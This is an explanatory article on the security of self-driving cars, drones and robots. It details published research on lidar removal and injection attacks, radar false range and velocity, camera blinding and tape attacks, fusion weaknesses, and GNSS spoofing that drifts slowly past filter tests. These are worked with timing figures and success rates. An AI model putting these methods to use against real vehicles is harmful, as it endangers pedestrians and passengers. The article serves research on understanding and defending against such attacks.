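# Security of AI in self-driving cars, drones and robots, and what trust in their behaviour requires

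## How AI controls a car, a drone or a robot

Self-driving cars, drones and robots use artificial intelligence (AI) to interpret sensor data and choose physical movements. Their software combines ordinary code with machine-learning models, which engineers train on examples instead of programming rule by rule. Anyone who can alter this software or its inputs can change how a heavy or fast machine moves, sometimes with a printed sign or a radio signal. Securing these machines therefore requires much more than protecting passwords and networks.

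The autonomy stack is the chain of software that turns sensor data into motion. It usually has five stages: perception (what is around the machine), localisation (where the machine is), prediction (what others will do next), planning (which path to take) and control (how to steer, brake or drive the motors). The stack runs on a platform, meaning the onboard computers, operating system, firmware, communication software and networks.

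### One moment in a robotaxi's drive

Suppose a robotaxi, or driverless taxi, is travelling at 45 kilometres an hour towards a green light when a cyclist comes out from behind a parked van 40 metres ahead. The car will cover that distance in just over three seconds.

Control starts with sensors. The sixth-generation vehicle of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, carries 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars with overlapping views out to 500 metres, according to Waymo (2024). Cameras record colour and lettering, so the vehicle uses them to read traffic lights and signs. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return. Light reflected by a cyclist 40 metres away comes back after about 270 billionths of a second, and millions of such timings form a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar uses radio waves and produces a coarser picture, but it measures speed as well as distance and keeps working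 in rain and fog. The vehicle also has microphones, and Waymo (2026) reports that these often pick up a siren and its direction before the emergency vehicle comes into view.

Perception turns this data into a list of objects. A neural network processes a camera image and outputs boxes, each with a label and a confidence score ("cyclist, 0.93"), and similar networks find boxes in the lidar points. Sensor fusion combines information from the sensors into one estimate. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of attacks on the perception of self-driving cars, describes two kinds of fusion. Early fusion joins raw or lightly processed data before detection. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector. The software projects the lidar box onto the camera image and divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. If the result exceeds a set threshold, the software counts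 the two boxes as one cyclist.

The car also needs its own position, often to within centimetres, or it cannot tell whether the cyclist is in its lane. Waymo surveys each area beforehand and matches live sensor data against the stored map, because satellite positioning can lose its signal, as Waymo explains. Inertial sensors (accelerometers and gyroscopes) track the car's motion from moment to moment. A common tool for merging position data of this kind is the Kalman filter, which in one dimension comes down to two lines:

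new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K = P / (P + R)

P is the variance of the prediction and R is the variance of the measurement. With a typical error of 20 centimetres in the prediction and 10 in the measurement, K is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01), or 0.8, so the estimate moves four-fifths of the way from the prediction to the measurement. The formula does not test whether the measurement is genuine. R describes only noise, and a false signal can have very little noise, so designers have to add a separate check.

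Next, the prediction model generates several possible paths for the cyclist, such as riding on across the road, turning into the lane or stopping. The planner then picks a trajectory for the car that stays clear of the likely ones, and in this case the car brakes gently. Control software converts the trajectory into brake pressure and steering angle. A standard method, proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, adds three terms based on the gap between the planned and actual state: its present value, its accumulated past and its rate of change. The loop then starts again with new sensor data.

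Most of this chain now depends on learned models. Waymo (2021) already described using machine learning throughout perception, behaviour prediction and planning. Kalman filters and PID controllers, however, are conventional code. Planning can use either approach. *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (Neupane, Mitra and colleagues, 2023) lists both classic planners such as A*, which searches a graph for an efficient route, and planners that learn by trial and error in simulation. Each stage treats the output of the one before it as correct, which Khan and colleagues call a critical trust assumption. If perception misses a cyclist, even a flawless planner can plan a path that hits them.

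### The same chain in a drone and in a robot

A small drone doesn't need most of that. Khan and colleagues note that drones and other robots often have simpler stacks, some of which rely heavily on inertial sensors and satellite navigation, or on optical flow, which estimates motion from how patterns shift between camera frames. In a typical multi-rotor drone, an inner control loop reads the gyroscopes many times a second and adjusts each motor to hold the craft steady. A slower outer loop compares the satellite position with the next point on the route and tilts the craft towards it. All of this can be conventional code. A radio link carries the pilot's commands up and video and flight data down. If the link fails, many drones follow a preset rule such as hovering, landing or flying home.

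The drone uses learned models when it has to follow a chosen person or vehicle. A neural network locates the target in each video frame, and the flight software keeps it in view. Cars and drones are therefore vulnerable to quite different attacks. A false satellite position may directly steer a basic drone off course, while a car that checks its position against a map could detect the error. A misleading pattern on a road sign has no effect on a drone that flies by coordinates.

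A robot in a kitchen or warehouse may start from a spoken or typed request, such as "put the red cup in the sink." In one design, a large language model turns the request into a written plan. Xing, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* that such models often produce structured text, in a format like JSON, which separate control modules then execute. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and the verbal instruction and outputs movements without a written plan, for instance small changes in the position of the gripper or the angle of each joint. Conventional motor controllers usually carry out these movements. Neupane and colleagues also describe robots that learn to walk and grasp through reinforcement learning, in which the software tries actions and receives numerical rewards or penalties.

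### Modular, end-to-end and mixed designs

The five-stage chain is a modular design, which lets engineers inspect what passes between the stages. If the car failed to brake, they can check the log to see whether the cyclist was missing from the object list or present but misjudged. The drawback is a growing number of specialised, interdependent parts. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes separate models for pedestrians, cars and green lights, an arrangement that became unmaintainable as the service grew.

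An end-to-end design replaces the chain with one trained model. Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* presents Waymo's research model EMMA, which takes camera images, a route command such as "turn left" and a text description of the car's recent motion, and outputs the points that the car should pass through next. A VLA applies the same idea to robots, with a free-form instruction in place of the route command. Training can improve the whole path from image to movement at once, without engineers deciding in advance which facts about the scene matter. But an end-to-end design may have no object list, which is the obvious place to look for a mistake or a manipulation.

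Waymo's production system sits between the two. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a foundation model with two input branches. A sensor fusion encoder merges camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. A vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, handles rare scenes that need interpretation, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear. Waymo considers such models too slow and too weak in spatial awareness for real-time control, so this branch supplies hints to the driving software. A world decoder then uses both outputs to generate predictions and candidate trajectories. The components exchange learned numerical representations, as in an end-to-end model, but the system also produces explicit objects and road layouts that other software can check. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) also lists text prompts among the foundation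 model's inputs, so language is used in this driving system as well as in robots.

These large models do not fit in a car, so Waymo uses them to train smaller student models that run on board. A separate layer, which Waymo calls a hard backstop, checks every trajectory against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it. This is the company's account of its own product. The validation layer is itself partly AI-based. It also uses signals from the world decoder, which suggests that it gets at least some of its information from the model it checks. The layer may work very well against planning errors, but it could do much less against a false input that hides a cyclist from both the model and the layer.

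### Robotaxis in service in 2026

Robotaxis have left the pilot stage. Waymo has roughly 4,000 cars, and *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) relays a report from the news site Semafor that the company wants 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. Those targets come from unnamed people familiar with the plans. The service covers 15 US cities, according to Alphabet's October results as reported in IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026).

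*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses data from California's regulator to report 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state in September, about 51,000 a day. Over the third quarter, the cars drove 33.3 million miles there, nearly half of them with nobody aboard. The data also includes 161,824 stops at which Waymo's remote staff helped a car, or 4.9 per thousand miles, which shows that driverless cars still depend on a working connection to people elsewhere.

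Texas had 988 Waymo vehicles and 420 Teslas on its register of self-driving vehicles in early September, and 45 of the Teslas were Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals (林, 2026, *無人計程車最大風險是駭客 專家：仍比人類開車安全*). Chinese operators work at a similar scale. Pony AI had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and aimed to have 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its stock-exchange filing, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). Baidu's service, Apollo Go, had reached 30 cities by October and drove about 34 million kilometres autonomously in the third quarter, according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), an article on Baidu's results.

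### Why an attacker differs from a fault

Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm, whatever the cause, while security is protection against deliberate interference. The two overlap but are not the same. Someone who copies a robot's camera footage breaches its security but may injure nobody, and a worn brake can kill without any attacker. Xing and colleagues divide the causes of harm into external ones, such as bad weather and attacks, and internal ones, such as hardware faults and software bugs. They add a mixed group, in which an outsider exploits an internal flaw, as in many attacks on computers.

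Safety engineers have long dealt with random faults mainly through redundancy. If each of two sensors fails independently in one hour out of 10,000, both will fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. Waymo's cars have a second computer, duplicate steering and braking, two inertial systems that check each other, and independent collision avoidance.

One attacker can interfere with both sensors at the same moment, so their failure probabilities can't be multiplied as if the failures were independent. The second computer brings the car to a safe stop when it detects that the first has failed, but a hardware check would not detect a fault if the first computer were correctly processing false data.

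An attacker can trigger a flaw where it will do the most harm. A perception flaw that natural conditions trigger once in ten million miles would appear about three times a quarter at Waymo's California mileage, perhaps on an empty road at low speed. Someone who knows the trigger can cause the same failure at a busy crossing, and again the next day. How often this will happen is hard to estimate from test miles under ordinary conditions, because it depends on the attacker's intentions.

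Cars in a fleet share software, so an attack that works on one can be repeated on others. Neupane and colleagues recount how a remote hack of a moving Jeep Cherokee led Fiat Chrysler to recall 1.4 million vehicles in 2015. Kara Kockelman, a transport engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told Taiwan's Central News Agency in September 2026 that hacking is the biggest risk for robotaxis, although she expects them to be safer than human drivers in general.

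### What the attacker can reach, and what the attacker knows

Security researchers describe an attacker by access and by knowledge. Access determines which part of the machine the attacker can influence.

| Access | What it lets an attacker change | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Objects in the scene | The shapes, markings and words that sensors record | Presence along the machine's route |
| Radio range, or line of sight for lasers | Satellite signals, sensor echoes, a drone's control link | A transmitter near enough to reach the receiver |
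| Local network | Messages between the machine, its controller and its internal computers | A connection to the same wireless or wired network |
| Cloud account | Commands, settings or updates for every machine under that account | Stolen credentials or a flaw in the online service |
| Supply chain | Models, code or components before the owner receives them | A foothold at a supplier or in a public software source |
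| Hardware | The memory, storage and wiring of one machine | Time alone with it |

The rows differ in both the access an attacker needs and the number of machines affected, so they cannot simply be ranked by danger. Someone with a poster needs no technical entry but affects only the machines that pass it, whereas someone with a cloud account may reach a whole fleet from another continent. Attackers can also extend their access. A person on the local network who obtains root access (full administrative control of a computer) may no longer need to deceive any sensor.

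Xing and colleagues divide attackers' knowledge into three standard levels. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and parameters and can calculate which change to an input will do the most damage. Such access is common with open-source models, since anyone can download them. A grey-box attacker has partial access, typically through a high-level programming interface, but does not control the components underneath. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs.

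Keeping a model secret protects it less than these labels imply. A black-box attacker can build a similar model, use it to find a harmful input and try that input on the target, which sometimes works. Consumer drones and robots offer a more direct route, because an attacker can buy one, take it apart and use what it reveals against other machines of the same type.

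## False signals sent to cameras, lidar and radar

Cameras, lidar and radar turn light or radio waves into data that the rest of the autonomy software uses. Anyone who can direct the right light or radio waves at a sensor can therefore change what the machine detects without breaking into its software. Spoofing sends a sensor a false signal that it processes as real, while jamming masks the true signal with noise. The possible effects of either attack depend on how the sensor measures.

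### How a false pulse moves an object

The laser light that a lidar times travels out and back, so

range = c × delay / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300 million metres a second. For the cyclist 40 metres ahead, the delay is about 267 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). A return that arrives 66.7 nanoseconds early, after about 200, gives a range of 30 metres and places the cyclist 10 metres too close. Each nanosecond corresponds to 15 centimetres, so an attacker who wants to put a point in an exact place needs very good timing.

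A plain laser pulse contains nothing that identifies its sender. As *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains, the attacker's light and the real echo share one physical channel, and the receiver accepts both. The false pulse only has to be stronger than the echo, which is usually not hard because a distant coat or car door reflects very little of the lidar's light back to it.

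The earliest attack, by Petit and colleagues, relayed the lidar's pulses back to it from another place. A relay can't return a pulse before receiving it, so the false points it creates lie farther away than the attacker. To make a false obstacle appear between the attacker and the car, the attacker must send the false pulse before the lidar's own pulse arrives, which requires knowing the lidar's scan pattern and its current position in that pattern. Shin and colleagues managed this, and a later attack by Cao and colleagues succeeded 75% of the time against the lidar perception of Apollo, Baidu's driving software, according to *An Anomaly Behavior Analysis Framework for Securing Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2023).

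Hiding a real object is more dangerous than inventing one, because a car that brakes for a false object at least comes to a stop. Kim and Kaur (2024), in *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception*, point out that a lidar treats a pulse with no return as empty space. One kind of removal attack uses precise timing to move all of an object's points far into the distance, or so close that they fall below the sensor's minimum range. In another kind, which needs no timing, the attacker floods the receiver with rapid pulses that overwrite the true echoes with random distances, so a pedestrian appears as scattered points. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of lidar attacks, describes this second kind as an adaptation of older attacks that saturated the sensor with continuous light.

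### What newer lidars changed

Many newer lidars randomise the timing of their pulses. This defeats attacks that depend on predicting the next pulse, but not attacks that flood the sensor with pulses. Some models also use pulse fingerprinting, in which the lidar sends pulses in pairs, varies the interval within each pair, and accepts a return only if its interval matches.

Fingerprinting gives considerable protection against the existing flooding attack, which removed at most about 20% of the points from two lidars with this feature in tests by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), reported in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. But the receiver has to allow some error in the interval between pulses, so a dense stream of pulses sometimes matches by chance. The team models the chance of a match as the permitted error divided by the spacing of the attacker's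 pulses, up to a maximum of 1. By concentrating the flood on the moments when the lidar scanned the chosen object, they removed 100% of the points on one lidar and 96% on the other, within a window 20 degrees wide and 16 high. The attack weakens as the window grows, and at 60 degrees wide it removed only 38% of the points on the second lidar.

Manufacturers added both features to stop lidars on neighbouring cars from disturbing one another. They have little room to strengthen the fingerprint with a longer code, a constraint with no equivalent in network cryptography. Every extra pulse adds laser power, which can harm people's eyes, and dividing the same power among more pulses shortens the lidar's range.

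### Lidar spoofing against a moving car

Before Sato and colleagues' work, researchers had tested lidar spoofing only on targets moving at about 5 km/h or less, and from at most 15 metres away. Aiming gets harder with distance, since a one-degree error at 100 metres misses by 1.7 metres. The team built a roadside device that finds a lidar by its infrared light and turns to follow it. The parts cost about $2,300, though the team also used more expensive laboratory instruments.

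The test took place on a private road. A human drove a car with a lidar on its roof past a pedestrian who stood two metres outside the lane, four times at each of six speeds from 10 to 60 km/h. The device stood 10 metres from the pedestrian, and the attack began when the car was about 110 metres away. The table gives the results at 60 km/h, along with how often the software detected the pedestrian without an attack.

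| Distance to pedestrian | No fingerprinting: attack success | No fingerprinting: detection without attack | Fingerprinting: attack success | Fingerprinting: detection without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 89% | 100% | 70% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 87% | 53% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 100% | 50% | 49% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 100% | 72% | 50% |
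| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 32% |

Without an attack, the software for the lidar that lacked fingerprinting detected the pedestrian every time between 10 and 40 metres. Under attack, it almost never detected the pedestrian until the car was 20 metres away, which is the braking distance at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time. The attack was no less effective at higher speeds.

The fingerprinting result is much weaker than its success rate suggests. At 20 to 30 metres the attack succeeded half the time, but the software missed the pedestrian about half the time even without the attack, so little of that success can be attributed to the laser. Sato and colleagues attribute the drop in success to their receiver, which sometimes failed to detect the lidar's light.

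Injection also worked when the car was moving at speed. When the car was 20 to 30 metres from the device, an older lidar with a predictable scan registered an average of 1,016 false points, which formed the shape of a wall.

To test the attacks on a vehicle driving itself, which these runs had not done, the team used a small autonomous vehicle running Autoware.ai, an open-source autonomy stack. In this closed-loop test, the software's outputs moved the vehicle and so changed its next inputs. At 5 km/h, the vehicle stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car when there was no interference, but drove into the inflatable car under the removal attack. At 15 km/h, a false wall stopped the vehicle and kept it stopped for as long as the attack lasted. The vehicle had an older lidar, and the software used lidar alone to detect obstacles, so the crash is poor evidence about a robotaxi that also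 has cameras and radar. Sato and colleagues accept that commercial operators may have their own countermeasures, and they warned several companies before publishing.

*PhantomLiDAR* (2024) describes an attack that disturbs the lidar with electromagnetic interference instead of a laser. This requires less careful aim, but the attacker must be much closer. In tests with a vehicle moving below 10 km/h, the attack hid objects in 167 of 200 attempts from within four metres. The attack in *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) needs no transmitter because it uses mirrors to redirect the lidar's own pulses. This can add or hide an object, and the paper shows the effects on Autoware.

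False points can also mislead a machine that finds its own position by scan matching, which fits live lidar data to a stored map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) introduces a score for how vulnerable the matching is to spoofing, uses it to guide the attack, and reports the first real-world spoofing of a lidar robot's self-positioning over a long journey. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) injects points that change over time, and defeats the matching even in cluttered surroundings, which offer more features to match than a long corridor or a plain wall. Satellite navigation could reveal the error, but attackers can spoof that as well.

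### False range and false velocity in radar

A typical car radar sends out a chirp, a radio tone whose frequency climbs at a steady rate. By the time the echo returns, the outgoing tone has climbed further. The radar measures the difference, called the beat frequency, and calculates

range = c × beat frequency / (2 × slope)

where the slope is the rate at which the tone climbs. Suppose it climbs by 30 megahertz every microsecond. An echo from 50 metres away returns after a third of a microsecond, which gives a beat frequency of 10 megahertz. If an attacker transmits a copy of the chirp that produces 8 megahertz instead, the radar reports an object at 40 metres. The attacker can achieve this by shifting the copy's frequency as well as by delaying it, so the false object may appear nearer than the transmitter. A relayed lidar pulse can't do that.

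Radar obtains velocity from a sequence of chirps. An approaching object is slightly closer each time, so the phase of its echo (the position within the wave's cycle) changes from one chirp to the next:

velocity = wavelength × phase change / (4π × time between chirps)

If a radar has a wavelength of 4 millimetres and sends chirps 50 microseconds apart, a phase change of a quarter of a cycle between successive echoes indicates a speed of 10 metres a second, or 36 km/h. An attacker who adds that change to successive false echoes can make a stationary object appear to approach the car at that speed. Khan and colleagues list radio attacks that create phantom obstacles, hide real vehicles, or alter apparent speed so that a car misjudges whether the vehicle in front is braking.

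Evidence on radar is fairly thin. Yan and colleagues jammed and spoofed the radar of a Tesla Model S some years ago, and also blinded its cameras. But of the 48 attack studies Khan and colleagues reviewed, only seven concern radar, compared with seventeen each for cameras and lidar. This gap matters because radar is the sensor cars depend on most in fog and heavy rain.

### Light, projections and sound against cameras

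A camera lens focuses light onto a grid of pixels, each of which measures the light it receives during the exposure. Above a certain amount of light, the pixel turns white and all detail is lost. An attacker can therefore blind a camera with a bright enough light, but the power required grows exponentially with distance, according to *Sensor Data Validation and Driving Safety in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022). The surrounding light also affects the result. A car can detect a completely white image as a fault and respond to it. The paper suggests that an attacker would do better to mislead the detector by covering part of the image with a bright spot.

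Projection gives the attacker more control. A projector can throw a picture onto a road or a sign, or send it straight into the lens. Laskov (2026), in *Fooling and blinding self-driving cars in different ways*, picks out one example from a survey by Gupta and Passerone, in which a flashlight makes a 30 km/h sign read as 80. (Printed patches and camouflage also reach the car through the camera, but they exploit the perception model more than the sensor.)

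*Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021), a survey, describes how projected light can mislead drones that hold their position by optical flow. The light creates false features on the ground. When these move, the software calculates a drift that isn't happening, and the drone moves out of position as it tries to correct for it.

Sound can interfere with a camera's image stabilisation, which uses tiny motion sensors to measure shaking and compensate for it. Sound at a suitable pitch makes those sensors vibrate, so the camera compensates for movement that didn't happen and blurs the picture. Khan and colleagues include a study by Ji and colleagues in which this kind of interference caused detectors to miss objects, mislabel them, or report objects that weren't there.

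### Tape and scratches on the sensor

All these attacks require a person or equipment to be near the car at the right moment, but altering the sensor's surface does not. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) studies a small scratch that an attacker designs and makes on a camera's front optic while the vehicle is unattended. Unlike a projector or a poster, the scratch affects the camera's images wherever the car goes. Somebody has to inspect the camera to find the cause, because searching the scene for suspicious objects will not reveal it.

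In August 2026 a team from Munich presented *Perspective-Shift Attacks Against Optical Perception Sensors* at VehicleSec, a symposium on vehicle security. Laskov (2026) reports in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* that the attacker places a particular kind of tape over the lidar or the camera. The paper's title suggests that the tape bends incoming light, so that objects appear in the wrong direction. A lidar would then measure the light's travel time almost correctly but get the angle wrong. An error of five degrees would make a car 30 metres ahead seem 2.6 metres to one side, which is most of a lane. This figure is calculated from the geometry, not measured.

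Laskov thinks the attack may cause serious damage in the future. The attacker has to touch the sensors, but both are on the outside of the car, and Laskov doubts that owners ever check them for tape. A robotaxi has no driver to notice the tape, so detection depends largely on how often the operator's staff inspect the sensors.

### Whether several sensors protect one another

The usual defence against spoofing one sensor is to use others as well. If false lidar points are far out of place in the camera image, the software can recognise the conflict, according to Duke University's *WARNING*, an article on its engineers' research. *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) used simulators and recorded data to test vehicles with cameras and a central lidar. It found that attacks on the cameras alone had limited effect, but that an attacker with access to the lidar's data could cause critical failures.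 Attacks on the lidar do more damage because these systems get their distances mainly from it.

The problem is clearest in late fusion, because it matches boxes by their overlap in the camera image, which contains little direct information about distance. If a car is 20 metres ahead and a false lidar box of the same size is 25 metres ahead in the same direction, the false box is 0.8 times as wide and high in the image, so it covers 64% of the real car's box. With a matching threshold of 50%, the two match, and the planner may overestimate the distance to the car by five metres.

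*Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles*, from Duke University, describes a frustum attack, named after the widening pyramid of space behind any rectangle in a camera image. False lidar points anywhere inside the pyramid stay consistent with the image. The paper reports that the attack compromised six types of perception system, three using lidar alone and three combining it with cameras, and evaded three published defences against lidar spoofing.

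In early fusion, the software lines up the lidar and camera data, often on a grid viewed from above, using the known position and angle of the lidar relative to the camera. One network then searches the combined data for objects. It can use evidence that would be too weak from either sensor alone, but there are no separate detections to compare. Training determines how much weight the network gives each sensor, and ordinary driving data contains few examples of one sensor under attack.

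Designers have to decide what a vehicle does when its sensors disagree. If one sensor is enough to report an obstacle, an attacker who fools only the lidar can stop the car, but if two sensors have to agree, the same attacker can hide a pedestrian. No setting prevents both attacks. A cautious designer will probably accept more false stops, even though a fleet of robotaxis would then block streets. Consistency checks can reduce the problem when they compare features of the sensor data that the attacker has not made consistent.

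Additional sensors of the same kind may add less protection than their number suggests. Sato and colleagues note that lidars interfere with one another when they scan the same area, so probably only one lidar covers each area, and an attacker may need to attack only that one. They consider sensor fusion a useful defence but far from a sufficient one.

### What the 48 studies tested

The April 2026 review by Khan and colleagues lets readers judge how much of this research applies to cars with several kinds of sensor. It covers 48 papers published between 2019 and 2025, chosen from an initial 124. Of these 48, 41 describe attacks on the sensor input, seven on the processing and six on the fusion stage, with some papers counted more than once. Only four describe attacks on several sensors at once. Sixteen propose defences that rely on multiple sensors, often without testing whether the fusion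 software would withstand the attack in question.

Only 15 of the 48 studies include real-world tests, and even fewer test different weather or lighting. The review also found no study of an attack that degrades perception gradually. Few academic groups can attempt attacks on sensor fusion, because the experiments need synchronised equipment, expertise in several fields and often access to commercial software. The shortage of such attacks therefore doesn't show that fusion is hard to defeat.

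Khan and colleagues simulated an attack on a car's camera and lidar together. In their scenario, an attacker 10 to 100 metres away projects an infrared image of a pedestrian to the camera while injecting matching points into the lidar data. The two signals have to coincide to within 10 to 50 milliseconds. A car at 60 km/h travels 83 centimetres in 50 milliseconds, so with a longer delay the camera and lidar would begin to show the pedestrian in different places. To simulate the attack, the researchers pasted a real photograph of a pedestrian into recorded scenes from KITTI, a public driving dataset, and added a cluster of lidar points at the same place. The detector reported a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the scene.

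This result is much smaller than it sounds, because the test began with perfect false data. A detector that receives a convincing pedestrian from both sensors should report one. The simulation left out the hard part, producing that data with real equipment. Haze and sunlight weaken and blur a projected image, while too much laser power saturates the pixels. Car cameras have filters that block most light beyond about 700 nanometres, so an infrared projector invisible to people needs far more power. Creating the false lidar points would require exact pulse timing. Khan and colleagues acknowledge all of these limits.

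The paper describes the detector, PointPillars, as a fusion model but elsewhere lists it among the systems that process lidar points. If the version used in the experiment ignored the camera, the lidar points alone produced the 0.74 and the experiment did not test fusion. The recorded car also did not react to the phantom. On a road it would brake or steer, and the attacker would have to keep both false signals aligned from a new angle in every frame.

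## Attacks on satellite navigation

A satellite receiver, like a lidar, finds distances by timing a signal, but it sends nothing out itself and relies entirely on radio signals from space. Anyone who transmits on the same frequencies can interfere with the receiver, often from many kilometres away and without aiming at a particular machine.

### Position from arrival times

Each satellite in a global navigation satellite system (GNSS), such as the US Global Positioning System (GPS) or Europe's Galileo, broadcasts its orbit and the time of transmission. The receiver multiplies the signal's travel time by the speed of light, c, to get a distance. Its own clock is cheap, however, and an error of a millionth of a second changes every distance by 300 metres. The receiver therefore treats its clock error as a fourth unknown, alongside its three coordinates:

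measured distance = true distance + c × receiver clock error

Each satellite supplies one equation of this kind, so four satellites are enough. An attacker who makes one signal appear to arrive 100 nanoseconds late adds 30 metres to the measured distance to that satellite. If the attacker shifts all the signals consistently, the equations still fit together but give a false position.

Genuine satellite navigation signals reach the ground weaker than the background radio noise, and a receiver can pick them out only because it knows their code in advance. *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026) compares their strength to that of a couple of light bulbs more than 20,000 kilometres away. Received power falls with the square of distance, so the signal from an equally powerful transmitter 10 kilometres away would be about 4 million times stronger.

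GPS's designers published the civilian code so that any manufacturer could build a receiver, which means that anyone can also generate the signal. Military signals use secret codes. Civilian signals long had no way to prove their origin, until Galileo began the first open broadcast of an authentication signal in November 2021, according to EUSPA's *From Testing to Operations*. (EUSPA is the EU's space agency.)

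Jamming leaves the receiver without a position, while spoofing makes it calculate one the attacker has chosen. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, considers spoofing the greater safety risk. Its *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) explains that crews notice jamming almost at once, whereas a false position sometimes triggers no warning.

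### How a slow drift passes the filter's test

A machine with inertial sensors has an obvious check on its satellite receiver. The inertial data predicts where the machine should be, and a genuine satellite position should be close to that. Engineers call the gap between the two the innovation. A common test squares it and divides by the variance expected from ordinary errors:

test value = (measurement − prediction)² / (P + R)

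P and R are the variances of the prediction and the measurement, as in the Kalman filter described earlier. The software usually rejects a measurement if the value exceeds 3.841, which happens for about 5% of genuine one-dimensional measurements.

With the earlier errors of 20 centimetres in the prediction and 10 in the measurement, P + R is 0.05. A false position that suddenly jumps by a metre scores 1 / 0.05, or 20, and the software rejects it. A position 30 centimetres off scores 0.09 / 0.05, or 1.8, and passes. K is 0.8, so the estimate moves 24 centimetres towards the false position. The next prediction starts from there, and the attacker can again send a position 30 centimetres beyond it. If the attacker does this for ten updates, the estimate ends up 2.4 metres off, and every false position passes with a score of 1.8.

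The test can also make the software reject a genuine position. After only two updates the error is 48 centimetres, so a genuine position with the same stated accuracy would give 4.6, which fails the test.

A lower threshold would force the attacker to take smaller steps, but the software would also discard more genuine measurements. *A Security-Aware Edge Artificial Intelligence Framework for Robust Autonomous Decision-Making* (Silva, 2026) uses a higher threshold, setting a drone's test at 99% confidence to limit false alarms. In one dimension the threshold is 6.63, which raises the largest step in the example from 44 to 58 centimetres. Silva's system has other protections, including visual position estimates and limits on speed and distance to obstacles, and it reduced unsafe actions by more than 85% in tests with simulated attacks. If an anomaly lasts more than two seconds, the drone flies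 home, which is a questionable response to spoofing because the drone needs a reliable position to get there.

Adding up innovations (the differences between measurements and predictions) over many updates can expose a steady drift, because the attacker's errors accumulate in one direction while ordinary errors tend to cancel out. The attacker can respond by slowing the drift, but the attack then takes longer and gives other sensors more time to correct the estimate.

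### The Texas demonstration and the RQ-170

In June 2012, Todd Humphreys and his team at the University of Texas at Austin spoofed a small hovering helicopter drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, from a hilltop about 600 metres away. The team made the drone's calculated height drift upwards, so the autopilot lowered the drone to correct an error that didn't exist, and a safety pilot took over before it hit the ground. The demonstration showed that an attacker could move a drone without access to its control link or software.

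Researchers now routinely test attacks on satellite navigation. During Norway's annual Jammertest exercise, organisers fed false positions to a helicopter's GPS for 40 minutes, and the resulting track led into the sea, according to TechSpot's *Norway spent 40 minutes convincing a helicopter's GPS it was flying* (2026).

The best-known claim of a drone captured through GPS spoofing dates from December 2011, when Iran displayed a largely intact RQ-170, a US reconnaissance drone. An Iranian engineer told the *Christian Science Monitor* that Iranian specialists had jammed the drone's control link, which put it on autopilot, and then spoofed its GPS so that it landed in Iran instead of at its base in Afghanistan. US officials blamed a malfunction. Attackers cannot forge encrypted military GPS signals without the keys, though jamming those signals might make a badly designed receiver fall back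 on civilian ones. Neither government has published conclusive evidence.

### A self-driving car with lidar positioning

A self-driving car is a harder target than a hovering drone because it also compares lidar data with a map. In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) examined whether this stops spoofing by attacking the localisation software of Baidu's Apollo. Each second, the software combines one satellite position with five lidar positions and 200 inertial readings. Its normal positioning error is about 5 centimetres.

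Shen and colleagues first searched for the most damaging sequence of false positions in each ten-second window of a real drive. In 76% of the windows, even that sequence could not shift the position estimate by the 90 centimetres needed to take a car off a local road, because the lidar kept correcting it. In 14%, the error exceeded two metres, growing exponentially until the filter rejected the genuine lidar positions as outliers. The researchers call this the take-over effect.

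The effect appeared when the filter's uncertainty was relatively high for both its own estimate and the lidar's. Ordinary sensor noise and matching errors cause this uncertainty. In synthetic data without noise, the largest error was under 8 centimetres.

The attacker cannot see the filter's uncertainty, so the attack has two stages. The attacker, following in another car, first applies a small constant offset and watches how the target moves. If the target drifts towards the lane line, the filter is probably in a vulnerable period, and the attacker then rapidly increases the offset. The target steers in the opposite direction to the offset, much as the Texas drone descended when its calculated height rose.

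| | Driving off the road | Entering the oncoming lane |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation needed on a local road | 0.9 m | 2.4 m |
| Lowest success rate across six recordings, best settings for each | 97% | 91.3% |
| Average success rate with settings learned from other recordings | 84.2% | 80.7% |
| Success rate of random false positions, one recording | 3.7% | 0.2% |

The success rates above 90% are for attacks lasting up to two minutes, though success took about half a minute on average. They are also based on the settings that worked best for each recording, which a real attacker would not know beforehand, so the rates of 84.2% and 80.7% are more realistic. To find suitable settings, the attacker would test the same car model, for example by hiring robotaxis, and would need an average of 42 trips of 90 seconds each.

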